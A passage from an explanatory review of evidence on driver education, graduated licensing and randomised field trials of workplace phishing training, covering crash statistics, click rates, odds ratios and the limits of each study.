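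The main problem is that the two groups drove under different rules. More data would narrow the interval but would not fix this. Until they turned 18, the trained drivers faced limits on night driving and passengers, while the untrained drivers could drive at night with a car full of friends from the day they were licensed. Night driving and young passengers are among the greatest dangers for new drivers, so the restrictions alone could produce a large gap in severe crashes. Among trained drivers, those licensed at 16 had fewer severe crashes than those licensed at 17. The researchers note that the 16-year-olds stayed under the restrictions for the whole first year, while at least some of the 17-year-olds did not.

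The untrained drivers had also chosen to wait. Someone who gets a permit at 17 can avoid the course by taking the test just after turning 18. They might do this because of the course's cost, the distance to a driving school or a dislike of rules, and each of these could be associated with a higher crash risk. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully isolate the effect of training, and that the trained drivers may already have been more safety-conscious.

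They also suggest that 70% may be an underestimate, because untrained 18-year-olds should be more mature than trained 16-year-olds. That is possible, but Ohio's records cannot show whether maturity outweighs the restrictions and the differences between the people who chose each route.

### Nebraska's two routes to a permit

Nebraska allows a fairer comparison. At 16, teenagers there can get a provisional permit, which lets them drive alone with some restrictions. To qualify, they must either take a driver education course, normally with at least 20 hours in a classroom and five at the wheel, or submit a log of 50 hours of supervised driving. The minimum age and the restrictions are the same either way.

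Shell, Newman and colleagues compared the two routes in *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, which covered all 151,880 teenagers who got the permit from 2003 to 2010. About 53% had taken the course.

| Share of drivers with at least one | Course, year 1 | Log, year 1 | Course, year 2 | Log, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 11.1% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Injury or fatal crash | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
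| Traffic violation | 10.4% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol-related violation | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

In the first year, course graduates were 14% less likely to crash, an absolute difference of 1.8 percentage points. They were also more likely to be female, white, urban and from richer neighbourhoods, but adjusting for these differences did not shrink the gap. This is better evidence for driver education than anything from Ohio, because taking the course did not change which driving rules applied.

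The alcohol figures cast doubt on whether the course itself reduced crashes, though. After adjustment, teenagers who used the log had more than twice the odds of an alcohol-related violation in both years, compared with those who took the course. Shell and colleagues think the course changed students' behavior by teaching them about risky and illegal driving. A 25-hour course would have to be remarkably persuasive to have such a large effect. It seems more likely that teenagers who sign up for a driving course, or whose parents sign them up, were already less inclined to drink and drive. If so, they were probably also less likely to crash, even without the course.

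A hidden difference of this kind could account for the whole gap in crashes, but it would have to be large. Suppose that 9% of cautious teenagers crash in their first year and 15% of everyone else. If 65% of course students are cautious and only 35% of log users are, the crash rates would be 11.1% and 12.9%, the same as in Nebraska, even if the course had no effect. An imbalance half that size would explain half the gap, and the rest could be a real reduction of about 7%.

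The gap was still 12% in the second year, whereas the advantage of licensed trainees in the DeKalb trial had disappeared by then. A lasting difference in temperament would be more likely to produce this pattern than a head start in skill, which should shrink as other drivers gain experience.

Finally, the log users were supposed to have practised for 50 hours, but nobody knows how many of them did. If some families filled in the log without doing the driving, part of the course's apparent benefit is the benefit of having practised at all. The same uncertainty affects a 2007 report from Texas, cited in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Licensed to Drive, But Are They Prepared to Be Safe?*. In that report, teenagers taught by their parents had more crashes, and more serious ones, than those who had professional or school lessons.

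### What happened when the rules changed

Changes in law and funding can avoid some of these problems, because they affect everyone in a place whether or not they are cautious. In 1976 Connecticut stopped funding driver education in high schools. Nine school systems dropped the course, while others kept it with local money. *Crash involvement of teenaged drivers when driver education is eliminated* (Robertson, 1980) compared communities of similar size. Where schools had dropped the course, substantially fewer 16- and 17-year-olds got licences, and as a result substantially fewer were in crashes. Education Week (1999) describes what appears to be the same study and puts the decline at 27% per 100 residents of that age.

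The Connecticut study was not randomized, and districts that cut the course may have differed from those that paid for it themselves. But Robertson counted crashes among all teenagers in a community, so a change in who got a licence could not hide the result. The effect on licensing was probably larger than in DeKalb, where every student was keen to drive. The safety gain also had a drawback, because teenagers without licences could not drive themselves to work or school.

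A training requirement can increase early licensing, as happened in Quebec. The province required driver training only for people under 18 until 1983, when it extended the requirement to all new drivers. Before the change, people could avoid the expense by waiting until they turned 18. Afterwards, waiting no longer saved money, more young women got licences at 16 and 17, and crashes in that group rose. Evaluators found no reduction in crash risk among new drivers aged 18 and over.

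In Louisiana, a costly compulsory course had the opposite effect, and fewer teenagers got early licences. A course like that could prevent crashes even if its students learned nothing, because some teenagers who couldn't afford it wouldn't drive. The changes in all three places affected who drove, and none provides good evidence that training made anyone a better driver.

The results of Denmark's 1986 reform are harder to explain in this way. The reform introduced a more structured course with more attention to hazards and defensive driving. Crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% in a comparison group. If the affected drivers had followed the comparison group's trend, they would have had about 28% more crashes than they did (0.83 ÷ 0.65 = 1.28). Danes could not get a car licence before 18 under either system, so the course could not have led 16-year-olds to start driving.

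That makes Denmark the most encouraging of these cases. A stricter course may still have led some people to start driving later or not at all, and other changes in those years may have affected new drivers but not the comparison group. A fall in crashes per mile driven would be more convincing than a fall in the number of crashes.

Comparisons between places with different laws have produced some odd results. Shell and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 46 American states and 11 Canadian jurisdictions, in which compulsory driver education for learners was associated with a 34.5% lower risk of death among 18-year-olds but no reduction at 16 or 19. It is hard to see how a course could improve people's driving at 18 but not at 16, when most of them have just taken it.

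### Graduated licensing

A graduated system manages the risk of inexperience by controlling when and how new drivers use the road. In the first stage, a learner drives only with a supervising adult. In the second, the new driver can drive alone, but not in the most dangerous conditions. Nebraska's provisional permit, for example, generally bars solo driving between midnight and 6 a.m., with exceptions for work and school activities. For the first six months, it also allows no more than one passenger under 19 from outside the family. Drivers who complete this stage receive a full licence.

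The review *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies of graduated licensing and found 19% fewer road accidents (relative risk 0.81, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.88). *National Teen Driver Safety Week* (2014), from the CDC, the American public health agency, puts the reduction in crash risk among the youngest drivers at 20% to 40%. By contrast, *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, covers four reviews of driver education and related training, none of which found a reduction in crashes.

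The evidence for graduated licensing comes from weaker study designs than the evidence against driver education. Only two of the five pooled studies were randomised, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. The other three compared crashes before and after a change, which can make the change look effective when crashes were already falling. In the United States, the rate at which drivers aged 16 to 19 were involved in fatal crashes halved between 2003 and 2012. The CDC credits graduated licensing with part of the fall, but safer cars or less driving may also have contributed. Still, four of the five studies pointed to a benefit, and the pooled effect is much larger than any found in the large trials of driver education.

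Graduated licensing can also plausibly reduce crashes without relying on teaching. A 16-year-old who drives only with a supervisor cannot crash while driving alone, and one who obeys a midnight curfew cannot crash at 1 a.m. The driver has to follow the rules, but doesn't have to remember a lesson or recognise a hazard.

A 2013 study of American states provides some support for this. States that introduced a minimum learning period had 7% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16- and 17-year-olds, while states that introduced a minimum number of supervised hours had no significant reduction. If practice were the main benefit, one would expect the hours to matter at least as much as the calendar. (Hours are also easier to fake.)

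Delaying licensing can shift some crashes to later ages, and a study that follows only 16- and 17-year-olds will miss them. More American teenagers are now waiting until 18 or later to get a license, when the restrictions and lessons for younger drivers no longer apply. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, describes a project on these late starters in *Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers* (2025). The project will examine why they crash so much and whether extending training or graduated licensing to them would help.

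Some places let learners move through the graduated system faster if they take a course. Ontario requires learners to wait 12 months before they can drive alone, but only eight if they complete driver education. This creates the same problem as in DeKalb, because the course has to make its graduates safe enough to offset four extra months of driving alone.

### Britain after Driver2020

Most young people in the Driver2020 trial ignored the help on offer. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)*, a consultation that ran from January to May 2026, argues that such low uptake "points to a need for mandatory measures". Learners in Great Britain can currently take the practical test as soon as they have passed the theory test and can get an appointment. The department asked whether to require a minimum gap between the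 two tests, and whether to add compulsory practice hours, a logbook, a syllabus or online lessons. It did not state a preferred option.

Low uptake is a good reason to stop relying on voluntary aids, but it doesn't show that the same aids would work if the law required them. A compulsory logbook would probably increase practice. When Queensland introduced one, learners' average practice rose by more than 29 hours, whereas Driver2020's optional logbook made no significant difference. Given the American results on supervised hours, it is uncertain whether the extra practice would prevent crashes.

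A minimum learning period has better support. The Department for Transport found six evaluations of such periods. Four reported reductions in collisions of 5% to 33%, and two, both from California, detected no effect. The effect of the learning period is still hard to isolate. Quebec's 1997 reform, one of the four with a reported reduction, also banned new drivers from having any alcohol in their blood.

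The consultation did not propose limits on passengers or night driving after the test. In research for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, most of the 17- to 19-year-olds who took part preferred a longer learning period to restrictions on new drivers.

Northern Ireland, which sets its own licensing rules, has gone further. Its Assembly approved a full graduated licensing system in June 2026, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026). The scheme, the first in the UK, started on 1 October. Learners whose provisional licences begin on or after that date must complete a training programme and wait six months before taking the test, as nidirect's *What Graduated Driver Licensing means for learner drivers* explains. After passing, they display "R" plates for two years and face limits on night driving and passengers.

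Researchers can compare people who got provisional licences just before the October start date with those who got them just after. The comparison won't be perfect, because keen drivers had a reason to apply early. And because training, delay and restrictions all arrived together, researchers would not be able to tell which of them caused a fall in crashes.

### Reconciling the records with the trials

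The studies disagree partly because they count different groups of teenagers. The Ohio and Nebraska studies begin when a teenager gets a licence or permit, so they measure crashes per driver. Early in the DeKalb trial, training also appeared to reduce crashes by that measure, but not when researchers counted every student.

At Ohio's crash rates, 1,000 teenagers who get licences at 16 will have about 130 crashes in their first year, and 1,000 who wait until 18 will have about 180 in theirs. But by the age of 19, the early group will have been driving for two more years. It will have had more crashes in total if it has more than 50 in its second and third years combined. That is very likely, since 8.9% of Nebraska's new drivers crashed in their second year alone. So the 16-year-olds can be safer drivers than the 18-year-olds and still add to the number of teenage crashes.

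The rest of the gap could come from a combination of self-selection, driving restrictions and a small benefit from training. Most of the trials were too small to detect a 5% reduction in crashes per driver, and self-selection would make such a reduction look larger in the records. DeKalb's final results per licensed driver make even a benefit of that size doubtful over the long run. The trials are much harder to reconcile with lessons accounting for most of Ohio's 70%.

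Pennsylvania is one of 17 states that require supervised practice but no professional lessons, so the researchers running the trial there can offer lessons to some learners at random while the same licensing rules apply to everyone. If the lessons themselves made Ohio's trained drivers safer, the Pennsylvania learners who get them should brake hard less often than those who don't. A state that extended compulsory training to 18-year-olds could run a larger test and measure crashes, by introducing the requirement in randomly chosen counties first and leaving the driving restrictions unchanged.

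## Randomised field trials of phishing training

Phishing training is easier to test than driver education. A company can send thousands of employees the same fake attack and count the clicks within days. It can also choose who gets the training, which avoids volunteer bias. Employees will use email whether or not they are trained. The main drawback is that clicks on fake emails are a surrogate outcome. None of the trials below measured whether training kept real attackers out.

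### How phishing and embedded training work

In a typical attack, a criminal sends an email that seems to come from a colleague, a bank or the IT department. The email's story, called the lure, gives the reader a reason to click on a link to a copy of a familiar sign-in page. The criminal then uses any password typed there to get into the real account. Other emails carry a document that installs malicious software once the reader enables its macros, which are small programs inside the file. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, cite a series of attacks in 2022 and 2023 that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations.

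In embedded phishing training, a company sends its employees a fake phishing email and sets its filters to let it through. Employees who ignore the email see nothing more. Those who click see a page explaining that it was a test, with the clues they missed and some advice. The idea is that people learn best right after making a mistake. Some weeks later the company sends another fake email.

Only people who click see the lesson, so simply comparing those who have seen it with those who have not is misleading. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 exercises at a large research university. Staff who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people rather than to the lesson backfiring. A randomised trial avoids the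 problem by choosing at random, in advance, who will see a lesson if they click.

### The first large trials

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, sent three fake emails to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC, over about seven months in 2011. Employees in four groups got a lesson page if they clicked. The four pages gave the same advice, but each stressed either gains or losses, for either the employee or co-workers. The control group got a short notice that the email had been a phishing attempt, with no advice.

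The first email appeared to come from the company's timecard system, and 60% of the staff clicked on it. Among those who clicked, 34% of the people who got a lesson clicked again on the second email, compared with 36% of the controls. This comparison is fair because nobody had received training before the first click. The difference was not significant, and the wording of the lesson had no effect either.

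Across all staff, the click rate fell from 60% for the first email to 32% for the second. The control group improved about as much as everyone else, but a company without one might have credited its training. The second email seemed to come from outside the company, which probably made people more suspicious.

Only 173 of the trial's controls clicked on the first email, so the 95% interval for the effect of a lesson runs from about 11 percentage points fewer clicks to 6 points more. Probably few people read the lesson, too. In the third round, the median viewing time was 27 to 38 seconds, depending on the version, and Caputo and colleagues estimated that reading the whole page took over a minute. Some employees had closed it immediately because they thought it was part of the attack.

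*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a trial more than ten times as large. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, worked with a company with over 56,000 employees in areas such as logistics and finance. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them saw a lesson page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros. The other half saw no lesson.

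The half assigned to lessons did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the controls, and took 27% more dangerous actions (2,730 compared with 2,155), or about 4.6% of emails instead of 3.7%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the comparison includes everyone assigned to each group.

The researchers suggest that the lessons gave people a false sense of security. Among employees who remembered the page in a later questionnaire, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This would be risk compensation, in which people take less care because they feel safer. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and their answers do not show that those who felt safe clicked more.

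### Lessons against warnings from the boss

The ETH group then tried to separate the parts of embedded training. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company. Some employees got a lesson as soon as they entered their details on the fake site, and others got it the next morning. Some instead got a deterrent email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed.

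The table shows what share of the employees who entered their details at least once fell for two or all three of the emails.

| Group | People | Clicked on two | Clicked on three | Entered details on two | Entered details on three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 127 | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 151 | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Next-day lesson | 146 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
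| Deterrent email | 136 | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate lesson and deterrent | 143 | 31.5% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Immediate lessons significantly reduced how often people entered their details, but not how often they clicked. The numbers are small, with ten people in the control group entering their details all three times, compared with one in the lesson group. Deterrent emails did about as well as lessons at stopping people from entering details, and significantly better at stopping clicks. Adding a lesson to the deterrent made no detectable difference.

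Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded of the threat, not from what the lesson teaches. Their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost everyone who remembered the lesson page said they hadn't gone through it. People who had fallen for the emails could still explain how to recognise phishing, but they had been busy or distracted.

The deterrent also told the employee's manager about the mistake, so it was more than a reminder. No group in this trial received a plain reminder, but the controls in the Washington trial did when they were told that they had clicked on a phishing email. The lessons in that trial did not work noticeably better than that notice. The reminder explanation is therefore plausible, but neither trial was large enough to rule out a modest benefit from the lesson itself.

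### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, provide the most informative results so far. Their trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who each received one fake email in each of eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950:

- The control group saw an error page after a click, as if the link were broken.
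- The generic static group saw a page of standard advice.
- The generic interactive group worked through questions about a sample phishing email.
- The contextual static group saw the email that had just fooled them, with its warning signs highlighted.
- The contextual interactive group answered questions about that same email.

Employees in each group were split into four tracks that received the same ten lures in different orders, so a run of easy emails could not make one type of lesson look effective. The table shows how many people clicked.

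| Lure | Control group | Range across the four lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.4–7.5% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 8.5–9.4% |
| DocuSign request | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
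| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Averaged over the ten lures, lessons reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, from about 14% to 12%. The trial was large enough that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction amounts to about one fewer click for every 59 fake emails that reached employees in the lesson groups.

The choice of lure mattered far more. Across all groups, the click rate ranged from 1.8% for the password reset to 30.8% for the vacation policy. A company can therefore make its staff look well trained by sending phishing emails that are easy to spot. Dameff and Mirian (2025) said in a conference talk about the trial, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" They also urged companies to stop punishing employees who fail.

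In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Embedded training teaches only the people who fail a particular test, so in a typical month it missed about nine in ten employees, although many of them would fall for a later email.

The hospital system also requires a separate course on computer security every year. Employees took it at different times, which let Ho and colleagues compare them, and those who had finished it recently did not click less. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000).

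The study had no untrained group for the annual course, so this result could also mean that the course's benefit never fades. That seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that people forget much of their security training within months. If the course helped at all, employees who had just taken it should have had at least a small advantage.

### What an odds ratio of 0.905 means

Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of embedded training with a statistical model that adjusts for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. The odds ratio was 0.905 (95% interval 0.863 to 0.950). They describe this as a 9.5% lower likelihood of failing, but it is a 9.5% reduction in the odds, which means a slightly smaller reduction in the risk.

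If p is the share of people who click, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose that 14% of untrained people click, which is about the average for the control group. Then:

untrained odds = 0.14 ÷ 0.86 = 0.1628

trained odds = 0.905 × 0.1628 = 0.1473

trained risk = 0.1473 ÷ (1 + 0.1473) = 0.1284

The risk of clicking falls from 14% to 12.84%, a relative reduction of 8.3%. The same odds ratio would mean a 9.3% reduction for a lure that 2% of people click, but only 6.8% for one that 31% click, because the gap between odds and risk widens as clicking becomes more common.

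In this example the absolute reduction is 1.2 points, somewhat less than the 1.7 points in the raw averages, and both are small. The difference may be partly due to the adjustment for earlier failures. If lessons prevented some of those failures, adjusting for them hides part of the benefit.

### Who finishes a lesson

Few employees paid much attention to the lessons. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees clicked the button at the end to complete the lesson in only 24% of sessions, and in 16% of sessions with the generic interactive lesson. They did not seem to tire of the lessons, since they completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones.

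Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who were shown one but did not finish it (odds ratio 0.809, 95% interval 0.730 to 0.896). This is the trial's most favourable result, but it may reflect volunteer bias, because people who answer every question in an optional lesson may also read emails more carefully.

As with Nebraska's driving courses, a hidden difference between people could explain the whole result. Suppose careful employees click on 10% of fake emails and hurried ones on 20%. If 70% of finishers are careful but only 45% of the others are, the finishers will have 19% lower odds of clicking even if they learn nothing from the lesson.

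Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who finished the interactive lessons may simply have been more careful, but give a reason to think that the lessons did teach something. People who finished a static lesson were no less likely to click on a phishing link later than people who left it unfinished. If finishers were simply more careful, those who finished static lessons should also have clicked less.

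That argument is reasonable, but people who finish an interactive lesson are probably more conscientious than those who finish a static one, because they have to answer all the questions instead of just clicking a button. Comparing everyone assigned to each type of lesson avoids this problem, and the average phishing click rate was about 12% for both. But so few people finished an interactive lesson that even a real 19% reduction among them would have lowered their group's average by only a fraction of a percentage point. The trial therefore can't show whether interactive lessons work for people who complete them.

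### Compulsory training at a financial firm

Rozema and Davis tested training that was harder to skip, at an American financial technology company where employees had to complete their assigned training within a month. One group watched lecture videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practised on about 20 sample phishing emails. A control group got its training after the trial. Within three months of the training, everyone received one fake phishing email.

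| Group | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training yet | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Neither form of training had a significant effect on clicks or reports. Rozema and Davis say their results confirm that current phishing training is ineffective.

That conclusion is too strong for the comparison with no training. The company needed most employees to take their annual training on time, so the control group was very small. The 95% interval for the effect of training on the click rate runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of 3.5, so it includes a benefit as large as the 1.7 points in San Diego. The analysis also leaves out the 11% of people who did not complete the study, although the share was similar in all three groups.

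The comparison between the two kinds of training is much more precise, because each group had about 6,000 people. It suggests that the exercises reduced clicks by at most about 1.3 points compared with lectures alone. This discouraging result is better evidence about interactive training than the results for people who finished the training in San Diego, because nearly everyone in the exercise group did the exercises.

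The researchers also rated each of the 19 lures on the Phish Scale, developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On this scale, an email is harder to detect if it has few visible flaws, such as spelling mistakes or odd addresses, and if its story fits the recipient's normal work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the emails rated easy to detect, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

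Compared with the controls, trained staff seemed to do worse on easy emails and better on hard ones. Rozema and Davis report a p-value of 0.014 for this interaction between training and difficulty and call it non-significant, although it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the difference is real, training helps against the most dangerous emails, and this benefit is not visible in the overall average. But only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, and the researchers tested several hypotheses, so the result could easily be due to chance.

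Rozema and Davis were more optimistic in an earlier poster about the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), which covers about 4,000 employees. The group that did the exercises reported fake emails 37% more often than the controls and 25% more often than the lecture group. Rozema and Davis wrote "Training has an impact!" and recommended interactive training.

In the full paper, these differences shrank to 11% and 4%, and neither was significant. The poster probably used an early part of the same data, in which case its result was largely due to chance. The control group is too small to rule out a 37% increase over no training. But the interval for exercises compared with lectures runs from about 7% fewer reports to 15% more, which rules out the poster's 25%.

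### Reports, reminders and better lessons

A company can benefit from alert employees even if most of them would fall for a phishing email. If one person reports it quickly, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox. The 2022 ETH trial gives good evidence that this works. The company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached 100 people at a similar company, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely arrive within five minutes.

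The reports were also accurate enough to be useful: about 68% concerned emails that were malicious or part of the exercise. Software sorted the reports, so the IT department had to check about 1.5 emails a day by hand for over 21,000 users. In the last five months, employees reported 918 real phishing emails, which led the researchers to 252 larger campaigns. People kept reporting throughout the 15 months.

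Reporting has limits. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for only 9 of the 17 lures that drew both. When the report did come first, it was typically about half an hour ahead, so the security team has to act fast. Also, if an attacker emails only one employee, no colleagues can report the message.

The ETH result came from a large workforce with a convenient reporting button, and it does not show whether lessons increase reporting. The full Rozema-Davis trial found no significant increase in reporting after training. Employees in the ETH trial who received positive feedback on their reports later reported more, but they could get this feedback only by correctly reporting a malicious email. The comparison group included people who had only ever reported harmless emails, so part of the difference may reflect skill or motivation.

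The second argument for exercises is that they keep phishing in people's minds. If they work mainly this way, the effect should be larger when the emails come close together. The results roughly fit this. In the six-week ETH trial, lessons and deterrents reduced repeat failures. In San Diego, where emails came monthly, there was a small improvement. In the 15-month ETH trial, where they came about two months apart, lessons made things worse. But these trials also differed in their lures, lessons and workforces, and nobody has randomly varied the interval between emails in a trial of this size.

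*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of reminder in a trial at a Norwegian hospital. The researchers invited about 830 staff to fill in a questionnaire. Half of the questionnaires included a message meant to make people uncomfortable about the gap between what they know about phishing and what they do. The staff then received a fake phishing email. Of the 32 people who had seen the message, 14 (44%) clicked, compared with 22 of the 34 (65%) who had filled in the ordinary questionnaire.

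A 21-point fall in clicks would be remarkable, but the sample is so small that the interval runs from a 44-point fall to a 3-point rise. Most of the staff never answered the questionnaire, and 53% of them clicked. The message may be worth testing in a trial with thousands of people.

The third argument is that companies have been using poor lessons. Hydari and colleagues found that the design of the page people saw after clicking affected whether they clicked again. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that clearly asked people to report suspicious emails, could largely eliminate the tendency for one click to lead to another, while pages that marked up the clues in the email slightly strengthened it. Marking up the clues is common, and both Caputo and colleagues and Ho and colleagues did it.

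These results are suggestive at best. Each of the 17 exercises had its own phishing email and lesson page, so the effect of the page is hard to separate from that of the email. Everyone who clicked saw some kind of lesson, so the study cannot show that even the best pages are better than none.

Making the existing lessons compulsory does not look promising either. In the six-week ETH trial, compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice did not significantly reduce further failures, although that comparison included few people. The annual course in San Diego was compulsory, and about 84% of staff were up to date with it at any time. At the financial firm, 89% of those assigned to training completed the study. Low engagement can explain why optional lessons have little effect, but not these results. Employees who know all the clues may still not look for them when they are busy.

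### AI-written phishing

AI could weaken training further by removing the clues trainees learn to look for. Rozema and Davis point out that language models can write convincing emails at scale without the bad grammar that used to give many attacks away. They question whether the Phish Scale will remain useful, since it relies partly on counting such flaws.

None of the trials above set out to measure how people respond to AI-written emails, but they suggest roughly how much AI could help attackers. At the financial firm, people clicked on hard emails about twice as often as on easy ones. If attackers used AI to turn easy emails into hard ones, the click rate on those emails could rise by 8 percentage points, nearly five times the reduction from lessons in San Diego. This is only a guess, because a hard email also needs a story that fits the recipient's work, which fluent writing alone does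 not provide.

The vacation policy email in San Diego came from a vendor's standard library and fooled almost a third of the staff, so high click rates do not require AI. AI may matter more by making targeted emails cheaper to research and write, which would let attackers send them to many more people. Caputo and colleagues reproduce 2011 estimates by the technology company Cisco, in which a mass campaign of a million emails cost $2,000 and a targeted campaign of 1,000 emails cost $10,000. Each targeted email cost 5,000 times as much, but half of the people who opened one clicked, compared with 5% for the mass emails.

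### Warnings and phishing-resistant sign-in

Technical measures such as email warnings can help employees who miss the clues. The 2022 ETH trial randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short warning above each fake email and another third to see a more detailed one. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, those with short warnings 1,427 times (64% fewer), and those with detailed warnings 1,289 times. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant.

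This effect is far larger than that of any lesson, but it probably overstates how well warnings would work in everyday use. The company put the experimental warnings only on its fake emails. A real filter would also flag some harmless ones, and people might start to ignore warnings they see repeatedly, which is called habituation.

Phishing-resistant sign-in protects an account even after its owner has been fooled. An employee signs in with a security key, which is either a small device or built into a phone or laptop. The key is tied to the real site's web address, so on a fake site it will not produce a response that the attacker can use to sign in to the real one. A password manager also won't fill in a password on the wrong site, but its protection is weaker because the user can still copy the password across by hand.

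Ho and colleagues think an organisation with a limited budget would probably get more from such measures than from training, though they note that security keys can be awkward to introduce and use. Their trial did not test keys, so it gives no figure to compare directly with the 1.7-point reduction from lessons. The case for keys rests on how they work. A key checks the site's address each time, however convincing the email is, so it doesn't depend on the user becoming more suspicious of every new lure, as a lesson does.

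Keys protect only the sign-in. They would have stopped attackers from using passwords stolen through emails like the five in the ETH study that linked to fake websites, unless the company also accepted a password alone. They would not have stopped the malicious attachments in the other three emails, and they cannot prevent an employee from paying a fraudulent invoice. For invoices, the company would need another safeguard, such as approval from a second person.

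## Laboratory studies and pooled analyses of security training

Most published research on security training reports better results than the large workplace trials. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2023) collected 142 papers on teaching people to use computers safely at work. Researchers tested a particular course, game or exercise in 89 of them, and most of these studies reported benefits, whatever the topic or method.

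### The first embedded lessons and games

Kumaraguru, Sheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed PhishGuru, an early system for embedded phishing training, in the 2000s. In laboratory studies, volunteers handled emails in a role-playing exercise. Those who got embedded lessons made better decisions than those who got ordinary security notices, according to slides from the team's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory (2009). They still remembered the lessons a week later, and they had not become more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing.

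The team then tried PhishGuru at a Portuguese internet provider. People did significantly better two days after the lesson than on the first day, and about as well after seven days as after two. *School of Phish* (2009), a later field study with 515 participants, found that the benefit lasted at least 28 days and that a second lesson increased it.

Sheng also led work on Anti-Phishing Phil, a game in which a cartoon fish has to tell genuine web addresses from fraudulent ones. Games have since become the most common method in the research Prümmer and colleagues reviewed. In one, players invent passwords under a time limit and later retype them from memory. Their passwords became stronger, but researchers often test newer methods for clarity and ease of use rather than for their effect on behavior.

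### Skill and suspicion

Someone can catch more phishing emails by getting better at telling them from genuine ones, or just by distrusting more emails. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate (the share of phishing emails a person flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of genuine emails the person flags by mistake). Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells the two kinds apart:

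d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) = 0.25 and z(0.8) = 0.84. Shares below a half give negative values, such as z(0.2) = −0.84. Suppose a person judges 100 phishing emails and 100 genuine ones before training, and that training could change the results in either of two ways:

| | Phishing emails flagged | Genuine emails flagged | d′ | Correct overall |
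|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 1.1 | 70% |
| More suspicious | 80 | 40 | 1.1 | 70% |
| More skilled | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 80% |

The suspicious person and the skilled person would both score 80% on a quiz made up only of phishing emails, even though the suspicious person has learned nothing about phishing and now distrusts twice as many genuine emails. A second measure, the criterion, captures this shift. It equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a lower value means that the person is more inclined to call an email phishing. In the example, the suspicious person's criterion falls from 0.29 to −0.29.

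### How long the gains last

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) used these measures to study forgetting at a German state surveying office. All employees had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. The researchers then invited separate groups to a voluntary test at different times, and analysed the answers of 409 people. Each person looked at screenshots of ten phishing emails and ten genuine ones.

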